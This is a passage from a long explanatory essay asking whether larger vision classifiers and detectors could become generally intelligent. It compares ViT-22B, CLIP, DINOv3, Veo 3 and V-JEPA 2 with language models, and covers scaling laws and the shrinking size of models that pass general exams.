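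In practice, each label provides less information than that. If the network already gives the labelled class a probability of p, the label adds −log₂ p bits. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 1 in 1,000, so the label adds about 10 bits. Once the network gives the correct class a probability of 90 percent, the label adds only 0.15 bits. A more accurate network learns less from each new label. Mislabelled pictures are an exception, because a good network gives the wrong label a low probability, so the label adds many bits of misleading information.

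The ceiling is far higher for the networks in the table above. Google's private collection has nearly 3 billion images and about 30,000 possible labels. At one label per image, that is about 15 bits per image and 45 billion in total, 3,500 times as many as in ImageNet. Images can have several labels, which raises the ceiling, but the partly automatic labeling process made mistakes, which lowers the useful amount. The 45 billion bits equal 5.6 gigabytes, not much less than the 8 gigabytes occupied by the largest network's parameters. A shortage of bits is therefore a serious objection to a classifier trained only on ImageNet, but not to one trained on Google's collection.

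The calculation also leaves out the images. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, or 1.2 million bits before compression, while its label has 10 or 15. Both affect how training changes the parameters. Features that help to tell cats from dogs, such as outlines and the way legs join a body, may be useful for many other tasks. The network's design also contributes some information. So the ceiling limits what the labels add to the images, and a network may end up storing much more than 1.6 megabytes of information about how things look.

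What the labels do control is which knowledge training rewards. In the locker-room photograph, knowing about weight, embarrassment and practical jokes would not change any of the correct labels, so it would not lower the error, and training has little tendency to produce it. This is the main weakness in the claim that lower error requires more knowledge. It requires more of the knowledge that decides between labels, and once the remaining mistakes come from blurred pictures and wrong labels, even that stops helping. (Networks that learn without labels, like the 2012 autoencoder, have a different target.)

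### What boxes and labels can express

Even if a very large detector somehow learned how scales work and why the joke is funny, it could not explain the joke, because it can only return boxes or masks.

The form of a detector's output is only part of the problem. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2020, is also a kind of classifier. At each step it assigns a probability to each of about 50,000 tokens. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An image classifier with 30,000 labels has a vocabulary of similar size. People could even agree on a code in which the class names of a detector's boxes, read from left to right, spelled out a plan.

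But training would work against any such code. A box labelled "ladder" lowers the error only if there is a ladder in the frame. If a detector drew one because a ladder would help somebody reach a cat on a roof, that would be a mistake, and the next correction would make that output less likely. The better trained the detector, the more reliably it would leave the ladder out. If anything, scaling up makes this worse, since it makes the network better at the task it is trained on.

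Engineers could replace the detector's last layers and train the model to write plans. This might work well, but it would not show that scaling up is enough, because the training objective would also have changed.

### A classifier with 22 billion parameters

Google later trained a classifier about 12 times as large as the biggest one in Zhai and colleagues' study. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes this model, ViT-22B, the largest vision transformer at the time. It cuts each image into 256 squares and outputs a probability for each of about 30,000 labels. The team used 1,024 of Google's own chips to train it on around 4 billion images, going through the collection about three times.

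Enlarging the earlier design had not worked. At around 8 billion parameters, the error began to rise again after a few thousand training steps. The problem was in attention, the operation that sets how much each square draws on every other square. Some of the attention scores grew beyond 50,000, so that each square drew almost entirely on one other. Rescaling the numbers before computing the scores fixed this. The fix changed the design slightly but not the training objective, so ViT-22B is about as clean a test of scaling up as anyone has run on a classifier.

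The table compares its accuracy with that of smaller networks. Each network has frozen parameters and one added layer trained on ImageNet. ObjectNet contains household objects in odd positions and surroundings, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that earlier networks misclassified.

| Parameters (billions) | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.7 | 63.8 | 68.0 |
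| 1.0 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 77.5 |
| 1.8 | 89.0 | 69.6 | 78.8 |
| 3.9 | 89.3 | 71.5 | 81.6 |
| 21.7 | 89.5 | 74.3 | 83.8 |

The last increase in size, to more than five times the parameters, added only a quarter of a point on ImageNet but almost 3 points on ObjectNet, a harder test. Scaling can therefore still improve a model when its score on an easier test has nearly stopped rising.

The larger network also relied more on shape to recognise objects, as people do. Researchers test this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People go by the shape 96 percent of the time. Most vision networks do so only 20 to 30 percent of the time, so they can be very accurate while relying on texture, which people mostly ignore. One version of ViT-22B reached 87 percent. This is some of the best evidence that scaling up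 improves how a network recognises objects, as well as how often it is right. ViT-22B's confidence also matched its accuracy better than smaller networks' confidence did.

Scaling up helped less with outlining the regions of a scene. When Djolonga and colleagues trained networks to do this using only 1,200 labelled images, ViT-22B scored 44.7 and the network with 1.8 billion parameters scored 42.4. With more labelled images, the two scored about the same. The team also trained classifiers on the networks' features to label faces as "smiling" or "attractive", then compared how often they gave each label to men and to women. The gap was much the same at every network size. Djolonga and colleagues find this unsurprising, since an accurate classifier reproduces whatever gap its training data contain.

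None of the tests covered answering questions in words, writing sentences, planning actions or following instructions, because ViT-22B has no means of attempting any of these. By the earlier definitions, growing to 22 billion parameters raised its performance but left it narrow.

### The same compute spent on text

Vision networks may have stayed narrow only because nobody has trained them with enough compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute used to train AI models, finds that the largest vision and language models used similar amounts before 2020. Since then, the largest language models have used more than the largest image-only models, and the largest models have more recently combined text and images. Comparing a typical classifier with a typical language model would therefore mix up the effect of the task with the effect of compute.

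ViT-22B avoids most of this problem. A rule of thumb puts training compute at about 6 FLOP per parameter for each square of each image. With 21.7 billion parameters, 256 squares per image, about 65,000 images per step and 177,000 steps, ViT-22B used almost 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The usual estimate for GPT-3 is about 3 × 10²³, so the image classifier had slightly more training compute than the language model. Zhai and colleagues' largest network used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of GPT-3's total.

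GPT-3 could translate, answer questions, summarise articles and do simple sums, often from just a few examples in its input and with no change to its parameters. It made a lot of mistakes and was poor at many of these tasks by later standards, but ViT-22B, trained with at least as much compute, could only assign labels to a picture.

This comparison of two models is not a controlled experiment. GPT-3 had eight times as many parameters and trained on text, which is full of facts and explanations that pictures do not contain. The comparison can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data, which is hard to do in any case because predicting text requires text. It does rule out the idea that around 3 × 10²³ FLOP is enough to make a network general regardless of what it trains on.

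The argument about the ladder applies to a classifier or detector of any size, because more compute would have to overcome a training objective that penalises everything except correct labels. A defender of scaling up could answer that the threshold for images is higher, and no experiment excludes this for a classifier trained with a hundred or a thousand times the compute. When Epoch AI surveyed large models, ViT-22B was the only vision model near the frontier that did not generate images, so there is very little evidence from models of that size or larger.

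### Transfer to other visual tasks

A much better reply is that a trained network encodes more information than it can output. A classifier's features can be useful for tasks it wasn't trained on, which researchers call transfer. If a network trained only to label objects has also learned about geometry and motion, then perhaps a larger one would learn about nearly everything, and its limited output would be a minor problem that engineers could fix at the end.

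ViT-22B provides good evidence for the first half of this. Its training labels contained no distances, but Djolonga and colleagues froze its parameters and trained one simple layer to estimate how far away things were in photographs taken from a car. With this layer, 78 percent of estimates were within about 25 percent of the true distance, compared with 69 percent for a network with 3.9 billion parameters and 65 percent for a smaller one trained on less data. Adding a more elaborate network instead raised ViT-22B's figure to 91 percent. Its features therefore contained much information about depth, although one simple layer could extract only part of it.

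Video gave a similar result. The frozen network turned each frame into a single list of numbers, and a small added network with 64 million parameters learned to identify the action from the sequence. Together they were right 88.0 percent of the time on one standard test, compared with 86.5 percent for the 3.9-billion-parameter network. Systems that trained fully on video reached 91.1 percent.

Larger networks also learned new categories from fewer examples. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, a network with 5.5 million parameters reached 52 percent accuracy with ten pictures per class, and their largest network reached 85 percent. By Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns, this looks like an increase in generality, although his formula would also lower the larger network's score for what it had already learned from billions of labelled images. A larger classifier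 seems to become more general within vision.

This reply is weaker for skills beyond vision. Every new skill here needed an added layer or network and some further training on the new task, with correct answers supplied. The existing features gave that training a head start, but didn't provide the skill by themselves. The new tasks were also all visual. Depth and motion leave traces in pixels and help tell objects apart, so it makes sense that training to predict labels picks them up. The rules of chess, or the reason somebody might be upset by a high reading on a scale, leave few such traces and would rarely help with a label.

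The same division of labour appears in ViT-22B's most flexible use, recognising classes from their names alone. For this, Djolonga and colleagues trained a separate text network to produce features that matched ViT-22B's features for the corresponding images, so the combined system's ability to handle words came from training on text. That training took a million steps, each with about 32,000 pairs of images and texts. The system recognised 85.9 percent of ImageNet pictures with no labelled examples from ImageNet. It outperformed the versions built on smaller image networks, beating the next largest by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 2.7 on ObjectNet.

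### Similarity to the primate visual system

Another reason to expect generality from a larger vision network is that evolution produced general intelligence in animals that see. If scaling up made a network's vision more like a primate's, some of the primate's other abilities might conceivably come with it. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) tested the measurable part of this idea, which is whether scaling up makes a network's vision more like a primate's. The ventral stream is the brain pathway primates use to recognise objects.

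They trained more than 600 networks of several designs and sizes on different amounts of labelled data, then compared them with primates in two ways. For the neural comparison, they showed each network images that primates had seen while researchers recorded from their neurons. They fitted a simple formula to predict the recordings from the network's features, using 90 percent of the images, and tested it on the other 10 percent. For the behavioural comparison, they checked whether the networks confused the same objects with one another as primates did. A score of 1 would mean the closest match the data allow.

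With C as training compute in units of 10¹³ FLOP, the fitted curves were

behavioural match = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06),

neural match = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16).

These give a behavioural match of 0.39 at 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute and 0.65 at 10²³ FLOP. Over the same range, the neural match rises from 0.42 to 0.47. The behavioural match keeps improving, while the neural match is already close to its limit of 0.48. The same pattern appeared in networks trained without labels. With scaling, the neural match improved most for brain areas late in the pathway and least for the earliest visual areas.

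The behavioural match improves with compute, but very slowly. If the curve is extrapolated, it reaches 0.9 only at about 10³² FLOP, hundreds of millions of times GPT-3's training compute. That figure is very rough, because a small change in the exponent would change it greatly, and Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested. Their main training datasets had only between 1 and 2 million images, far fewer than ViT-22B's. They also suggest that other designs or kinds of training might overcome the limit on the neural match.

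The gap between the two curves matters more than exactly where either one ends. A network can come to make the same mistakes as a primate while its internal features stop becoming more like the primate's neural responses. Human-like recognition is therefore weak evidence that a network shares the primate brain's other properties. This plateau in neural similarity removes one reason to hope that general intelligence would arrive as a by-product of better recognition. It doesn't prove that a larger classifier must stay narrow, since a system could be general without resembling a brain.

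## What changes when the network is trained on a broader task

A ball that rolls behind a cardboard box for half a second is hidden for 15 frames of a 30-frame-per-second video. Training on labelled frames doesn't teach a detector to keep track of the ball during that time. Labellers normally mark only the objects they can see, so reporting the hidden ball would count as a false detection, and training makes that output less likely. SAM 3's tracker retains information about objects between frames only because its designers gave it a memory.

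Now suppose the training objective is to predict the next frame from the previous 30. When the ball is due to reappear, a network that has lost track of it predicts bare floor and gets those pixels wrong, while a network whose features still encode the ball's position and speed predicts a sliver of ball at the edge of the box and makes a smaller error. Training therefore favours features that represent the hidden ball, although no label marked it. Psychologists use the term object permanence for the knowledge that hidden things still exist.

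If the network received only the previous 10 frames, the ball would be missing from its input by the time it was due back, so training could not teach it to predict the return. Even with enough frames, training does little to reward remembering the ball. A ball 50 pixels across covers about 2,000 of the million or so pixels in a frame, or 0.2 percent, so a network could forget every ball and still have a low error.

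Language models such as GPT-3 learn from a similar objective. For a text of T words, training tries to make

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log₂ p(word t, given all the words before it)

as small as possible. (Real models use tokens, which are often parts of words.) Take a story in which somebody leaves soup in the freezer overnight, and the next sentence begins "In the morning it was". A network that knows nothing about freezers might give "frozen" a probability of 1/16, which adds 4 bits to the sum. A network that gives it 1/2 adds only 1 bit. Other sentences turn on arithmetic, geography or somebody's motives. A written account of the locker-room prank might go on to describe Nicholson frowning at the scale, and knowing why he would frown, which was no help in labelling the photograph, lowers the error at that point.

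The breadth of this task depends on the data as much as on the formula. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained some of their networks to predict only the answers to generated maths problems. That is still prediction, but it would not lead a network to learn about freezers.

### Pictures without labels, and pictures with captions

Engineers can also broaden an image network's training without training it to predict pixels. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a network with 7 billion parameters on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images. Two copies of the network receive different crops of the same picture, and training pushes the first copy's features towards those of the second, which is a slowly updated average of the first. One crop might show a cat's ear and the other the whole cat, so the features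 have to capture something the two crops share, which is mostly the picture's subject.

The team then froze the network and trained a detector on top of it with labelled boxes. The detector reached about 66 AP on COCO, compared with 63.1 for the enlarged Swin Transformer, whose builders had trained the whole network for detection. The labels taught the detector what to output but played no part in training the features it used.

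CLIP learns from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained one network for images and another for text. At each step the two networks process a batch of N pairs. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the features of image i and text j, multiplied by a learned constant, then the error for image i is

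−ln [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ].

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption out of all N. A matching term gives the probability of the right image for each text. With 32,768 pairs in a batch, picking the right caption provides at most log₂ 32,768 = 15 bits of information, about the same as one of Google's 30,000 image labels. But the distinctions the network has to make depend on the other captions in the batch. If one caption mentions a cat asleep on a red car and another a cat asleep on a blue one, the network has to detect the colour of the car. In the next batch it may have to detect the weather or the style of a painting.

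To classify a picture with CLIP, the user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the caption whose features are most similar to the picture's. CLIP got 76.2 percent of ImageNet pictures right this way without training on any of ImageNet's labelled examples. A standard network trained on all 1.28 million of those examples does about as well. CLIP was poor at counting objects, and on handwritten digits it did worse than very simple programs trained for the job. It can't write a caption, because it only compares pictures with texts that somebody supplies. SAM 3's encoders learned from pairs of images and texts in much the same way, which is why SAM 3 accepts any noun phrase.

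Captions may be less essential than CLIP suggested. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained networks called Web-SSL on 2 billion web images without captions, and CLIP-style networks on the same images with captions. They attached each network to a language model and tested the pair on questions about pictures. The caption-free networks kept improving up to 7 billion parameters, where they matched or beat the CLIP-style ones. This is good evidence that a larger network can learn from images alone much of what it would otherwise learn about them from captions. But the language model supplied all the words in the answers, and web images contain a lot of writing, for example on signs and charts. Training on a selection of images with more writing made the networks better at reading charts.

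### Veo 3 on tasks it was not trained for

A network that generates video has an even broader task, and its output is much less restricted than a list of boxes. It can outline a cat, move the cat or show what happens when it jumps. Veo 3, which Google released in 2025, takes a text prompt and, optionally, a picture to use as the first frame. Such models usually learn by diffusion. Training adds random noise to real videos, and the network learns to remove it. Removing the noise well from the frame in which the ball returns requires the same knowledge as predicting that frame.

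*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li et al., 2025) tested Veo on tasks it had not been trained to do. The Google DeepMind team generated 18,384 videos for 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured. The tasks included sharpening a blurred picture, showing which objects float, rolling a burrito and sorting numbers. For each of the 62 tasks, the team prompted Veo 3 twelve times and counted how many videos solved it. They used a generous standard, treating any success as a sign that the model had the ability.

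On tracing the edges in a picture, Veo 3's best result in ten attempts was 0.77, against 0.90 for the best specialised system. Some of the lost points came from edges that Veo 3 drew correctly but the human annotators had left out, such as foliage. On outlining separate objects, it reached an average overlap of 0.74, about the same as Google's image generator Nano Banana but below SAM 2. The 50 test pictures were easy, with one to three large objects each, and the score fell to 0.66 when the prompt asked for a white background instead of green, perhaps because so many videos use green screens. To outline the objects in one picture, Veo 3 generates eight seconds of video, or 192 frames, and the score is based on the best frame from ten such videos.

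In the maze test, a red circle had to slide to a green one without crossing a wall. On 5-by-5 mazes, Veo 3 solved 78 percent within ten attempts, while its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14 percent. If every maze were equally hard, Veo 3's result would correspond to a success rate of only about 14 percent per attempt, since 1 − (1 − 0.14)¹⁰ ≈ 0.78. If some mazes were harder than others, the average rate per attempt would be higher. Still, the improvement over Veo 2 took roughly half a year. Veo 3 also completed visual analogies involving changes of colour or size, but did worse than guessing on rotations and reflections.

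Before a prompt reaches Veo, a language model rewrites it, and that model might have worked out the answer and described it in the new prompt. Wiedemer and colleagues think this probably explains Veo's success at Sudoku. They treated the rewriter and the video generator as a single system, then tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve mazes, symmetry and guiding a robot, three of the main tasks, on its own from the same pictures. It couldn't do so reliably, which makes it unlikely that the rewriter alone solved those three. The test didn't measure how much the rewriting helped or cover the remaining tasks, and Gemini did beat Veo 3 on small mazes typed out as text. Running the same prompts with the rewriter switched off would be a more direct test.

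Even with these reservations, the contrast with ViT-22B is large. ViT-22B needed newly trained layers for each new task, whereas Veo 3 needed only a prompt. It is harder to judge how new the tasks were to Veo 3, because the web has plenty of videos of people solving mazes, and training on them would count as experience in Chollet's formula.

### Tests of reliability

A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* that video models were not yet reliable enough to reason alone. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 prompts in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, charts and medical images. Six models each made six videos per prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them from 0 to 4. OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72, and Veo 3 averaged 1.45. All the models were much better at producing steady pictures than at following instructions.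 Veo 3 averaged 0.54 for following instructions, and no model reached 0.6.

When asked to manipulate a particular cucumber, Veo 3 generated a new one. When asked to connect points in order, it tended to draw symmetrical patterns and kept drawing after the points were connected. It could follow a short path with few branches but failed on long ones. Guo and colleagues think the model makes these mistakes because it reproduces patterns it has seen and hasn't learned the principles behind them. A training objective that rewards plausible video would produce this kind of mistake.

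The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiedemer and colleagues mostly report the best of ten attempts, while Guo and colleagues report the average of six, so a model that succeeds one time in seven would score well in the first study and poorly in the second. Taking the best of ten is fine for a maze, because a short program can pick out the correct path, but it is little use where nobody can check the answer. MME-CoF is also small, and its grader is the model that, according to Wiedemer and colleagues, generally struggled with mazes shown as pictures, so I would trust the examples more than the exact scores.

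Studies from 2026 have mostly devised new tests instead of repeating the Veo 3 experiments exactly. In *VGI-Bench*, the most informative of these studies, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) noticed that video models failed more often on line drawings than on realistic pictures of the same problem, so some earlier failures may have come from the drawing style. Their 27 tasks use realistic pictures, and they kept a task only if at least one leading model solved a sample of it and at least one failed. An automatic grader multiplies a score for reaching the goal by a score for obeying the rules on the way. A rule broken x times earns 1/(x + 1), and the grader averages these values across the rules. A video that reaches the goal but breaks one of four rules once therefore scores 1 × (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4, or 0.875.

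ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0 out of 100. MiniMax-H3 had 44.4, Kling 3.0 had 44.0, Sora 2 had 36.7 and Veo 3.1 had 32.0. Because of how He and colleagues chose the tasks, these scores are useful for ranking models but are a poor guide to the share of all visual problems they could solve. The team also found that the models settle on a solution in the early noise-removal steps and mainly refine it in the later ones, so a wrong turn in a maze tends to remain and become sharper. The ranking may already be out of date, because *LabInstruct* (October 2026) cites newer generators, such as Gemini Omni Flash and Wan 3.0, that are missing from He and colleagues' main results.

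Mazes are becoming a worse test of generality. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training a video model on 30,000 examples of mazes and two other kinds of puzzle, so that model's success at mazes is no longer zero-shot. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) calls the Veo 3 results early evidence and leaves open whether video generators learn a structured model of the world.

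On ordinary vision tasks, generators have caught up with specialists faster than one would have expected from the Veo 3 scores. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) gave Nano Banana Pro a little extra training so that it would give its answers as coloured pictures, for instance with one colour for each object or distance. The resulting model, Vision Banana, beat SAM 3 on several tests of outlining objects and beat Depth Anything 3, a specialised model, at estimating distance. It could still generate images about as well as before. Without the extra training, generators remain less precise than specialists. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) finds that specialists produce sharper depth estimates, although generators do better on manga and other stylised pictures.

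Turning a generator into an object finder took a little training in how to format its answers, but teaching a detector to draw, edit and animate a scene would mean training most of those abilities from scratch.

### The scaling hypothesis

These results concern vision, but the claim that size leads to general intelligence arose mainly from language models. Its best-known statement is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen wrote soon after GPT-3 appeared. The strong version holds that once researchers have a design that scales well, they can simply train larger networks and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally", because that behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Branwen attributes a weaker version to DeepMind, in which researchers must still invent the right algorithm for each part of a mind before scaling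 it up.

Even the strong version of the scaling hypothesis doesn't predict that a giant cat detector will become general, because it requires varied experience as well as size. Branwen argues that small networks take shortcuts, such as memorising sums, and that these shortcuts fail only when the data are too varied to memorise. Past that point, the easiest way to predict the answers to sums is to do arithmetic. A network trained only to label cats never has to predict sums, so its training doesn't push it to learn arithmetic.

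Branwen describes what this would look like in text. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits for each. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning words and which ones go together reduces it to below 3. After that, the gains are tiny, even when they matter a lot to a reader. In a 72-character sentence about Janelle eating ice cream, a model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability needs one extra bit, or 0.014 bits per character. Branwen puts human performance at around 0.7 bits per character and argues that the last few tenths of a bit contain most of what people mean by intelligence, including understanding cause and effect and other people's intentions.

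He also lists reasons for doubt. There might not be enough text in the world, or a network might use all its capacity memorising facts and never learn to reason. His later essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) raises a more awkward problem, which is that even the small GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people can, yet is far worse than people at almost everything else. If so, a low average error can't fully explain general ability, and Branwen concedes that the simple account is missing something. People may predict the words that matter better than GPT-2 does, and the other words worse.

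Henighan and colleagues, at OpenAI, provided the most systematic evidence that prediction improves with scale in every medium. They trained the same kind of network on images, video, maths problems and text paired with images, and compared the results with earlier ones for plain text. For training compute C, the error followed the same kind of curve as that of Zhai and colleagues' classifiers:

L(C) = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α.

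L∞ is again the error that would remain with unlimited compute, here because the data are partly random. The second term is the avoidable error. The best network size for a fixed amount of compute is proportional to C^β. Halving the avoidable error takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, which gives the third column below.

| Data | α | Compute to halve the avoidable error | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 by 8 pixels | 0.19 | 40 times | 0.64 |
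| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.10 | 1,000 times | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.14 | 140 times | 0.71 |
| Maths problems | 0.17 | 60 times | 0.69 |
| Text | 0.048 | Unknown | 0.73 |

The values of β are all close to 0.7, so with ten times the compute, the best network was about five times as large. Later work on language models put β nearer 0.5. The text entry is unknown because Henighan and colleagues could not estimate L∞ for text. The low α for text describes the whole error, including the part nobody can remove, so it is not comparable with the others.

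Similar laws across media suggest that scaling up reliably improves prediction, but they don't explain generality. The maths networks improved as smoothly as the rest and could still do only maths. Henighan and colleagues also tested them on harder problems than any in their training. Larger networks did better on these, but only as much as their scores on ordinary problems would predict, so size brought no extra ability to go beyond the training data. The experiment was small and used generated problems, but its result counts against the strong scaling hypothesis.

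*larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lays out and disputes the argument for scaling, and expects larger language models to stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities. Recent ARC scores make that look wrong, but they don't clearly support the scaling hypothesis, because companies now train language models a good deal further after the prediction stage.

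### Why text may teach more than pixels

Prediction seems to improve with scale in every medium, but language models became general first, plausibly because a much larger share of the error in text depends on meaning. Henighan and colleagues estimate that a picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains about 6,800 nats, or 9,800 bits, of unpredictable detail. Knowing which of 1,000 kinds of object the picture shows provides at most 10 bits, about a thousandth of that. Janelle's pronoun accounts for 1 of the perhaps 70 bits in its sentence, or more than 1 percent. The two examples are not strictly comparable, but they show why most of the training of a network that predicts pixels can go to texture and noise.

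The compute needed to model every pixel also rises very steeply with resolution. According to the fitted curves, getting within one nat of a perfect model would take about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, a little less than GPT-3's training compute. It would take about 10³⁰ FLOP for 16 by 16 pixels and 2 × 10⁴⁶ for 32 by 32, which is the size of a thumbnail. Nobody needs a perfect model, and generators avoid much of this compute by working on compressed pictures. For compressed video frames of 64 by 64 pixels, Henighan and colleagues estimated that about 10²⁴ FLOP would bring a model within a few nats of perfect on the last of 16 frames.

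By contrast, people have already compressed the information in text. Someone who writes that the ball rolled behind the box leaves out the grain of the floorboards and keeps what a reader could use. Text also covers subjects that hardly show up in pictures, such as law or why a joke is funny.

The argument has gaps. Text leaves out what everybody knows, and few people have written down how a towel folds when it falls off a chair. Networks trained to predict pixels also learn meaning eventually. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image networks as classifiers, the larger ones kept getting better even after their pixel error had almost stopped falling. And a fair measurement of learning per FLOP would need a common test that favours neither words nor pictures, which would be hard to devise.

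### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He accepts learning by prediction, and once compared intelligence to a cake in which learning without labels is the cake itself, labelled training is the icing and learning from rewards is the cherry. Branwen repeats the comparison approvingly, but the two disagree about what the network should predict.

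LeCun argues that sight supplies knowledge of the physical world that text lacks. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 2 million bytes per second the optic nerves have delivered around 10¹⁴ bytes, comparable to all the text used to train a large language model. Branwen replies in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that the raw number of bytes means very little because most of what people see is repetitive. Somebody who stares at a screen for an hour receives billions of bytes but learns almost nothing from most of them. He adds that training on robot data, as with Gato, brought no improvement on other tasks, while robots have gained a lot from language models. I think the repetitiveness of what people see is a good reply to the byte count, but it doesn't show that text contains everything a child learns by looking.

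LeCun also argues that errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of going irretrievably wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.001, that is 37 percent at 1,000 tokens and under 1 percent at 5,000. This would be a serious problem for long answers if the assumptions held, but a model that notices a mistake and goes back can still answer correctly, and current models often solve hard problems by writing very long chains of reasoning.

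In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposes a network that predicts features and ignores details nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. The system would use these predictions as a model of the world, try out actions in it and choose the ones that lead to its goal. He thinks a language model that only produces one token after another does not plan in this way.

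*V-JEPA 2* (2025) is the fullest test of this idea so far. Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict the features of the hidden parts from the visible ones. Prediction would be trivial if the network gave every clip the same features. To prevent this, the targets come from a slowly updated copy of the network, much as in DINOv3.

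The team then froze the network and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, to predict how the features change when the arm moves. To use it, they give the robot a picture of the goal. The program tries out many sequences of movements inside the model and looks for

a* = argmin over a of ‖P(z_now, a) − z_goal‖₁,

where z_now and z_goal are the features of the current view and the goal picture, and P predicts the features after the movements a. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again. In two laboratories that contributed nothing to the training data, the arms picked up objects and put them in the right place in 65 to 80 percent of trials. Each movement took about 16 seconds to plan, compared with four minutes for a model that generated video frames. Skipping the pixels seems to save a great deal of computation.

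The tasks were simple, though, and the robot needed pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the final goal. It was also sensitive to the camera's position. V-JEPA 2 is good evidence that a network can learn useful physics from watching video, but much weaker evidence that language models can't learn it too. Assran and colleagues had to connect V-JEPA 2 to a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer questions about what happens in a video.

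## Whether general capability needs a larger network

A narrow network can be larger than a general one. The language model that Assran and colleagues connected to V-JEPA 2 is nearly ten times the size of SAM 3, but little more than a third the size of ViT-22B, which can only label pictures. It is less clear whether a general network could be as small as an ordinary detector. A small detector might also become part of a general system without growing. Either result would count against the claim that scaling up is necessary.

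Ordinary detectors are much smaller than SAM 3. The original DETR has about 41 million parameters, and the smallest versions of YOLO, a popular family of detectors for live video, have around 3 million.

### The smallest models that pass a general exam

A common test for comparing models is MMLU, a fixed multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, medicine, history and mathematics. Every question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25 percent. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracks the smallest model that scores above 60 percent. In 2022 that was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction.

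Phi-3-mini is still about 90 times the size of DETR, but ViT-22B is almost six times the size of Phi-3-mini and probably took more computation to train. Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini on about 3.3 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a fifth of ViT-22B's total. A high score on one exam doesn't make a model general, and Phi-3-mini makes plenty of mistakes, but it can also write programs, summarise letters and translate, none of which ViT-22B can attempt.

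Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured the same decline across many models. They define a model's capability density as

ρ = N̂(S) / N,

where N is the model's actual number of parameters, S is its test score, and N̂(S) is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. A 2-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

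To find N̂(S), the team trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law for their error on the correct answers. Most models this small only guess on the tests, so the team used larger public models to fit a second, S-shaped curve that converts error into test scores. The team then inverted both curves to convert a score into a number of parameters.

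Across 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming, the highest density at time t followed

ln ρ_max = A · t + B,

with A at about 0.007 per day. Density therefore doubled every ln 2 / 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the later journal version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months. The drop from PaLM to Phi-3-mini amounts to about seven halvings in 24 months, or one every 3.4 months, so the two measurements agree well.

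Some of this decline comes from training smaller models on more data. PaLM was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Phi-3-mini was trained on nearly 900. Xiao and colleagues' formula assumes that the reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens, so a small model that trains on 10 trillion gets a higher density partly because of the extra training. The tests are also public, and questions very like them can end up in the training data. Both effects exaggerate how much better designers have become at using each parameter, although the extra training still produces a small model that does well.

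The trend can't continue for long. If the minimum size kept halving every 3.5 months from April 2024, a network of about 10 million parameters, a quarter of the size of DETR, would pass the exam by October 2026. There is good reason to doubt this, because the exam tests factual knowledge, which a network has to store in its parameters.

### How much a parameter can store

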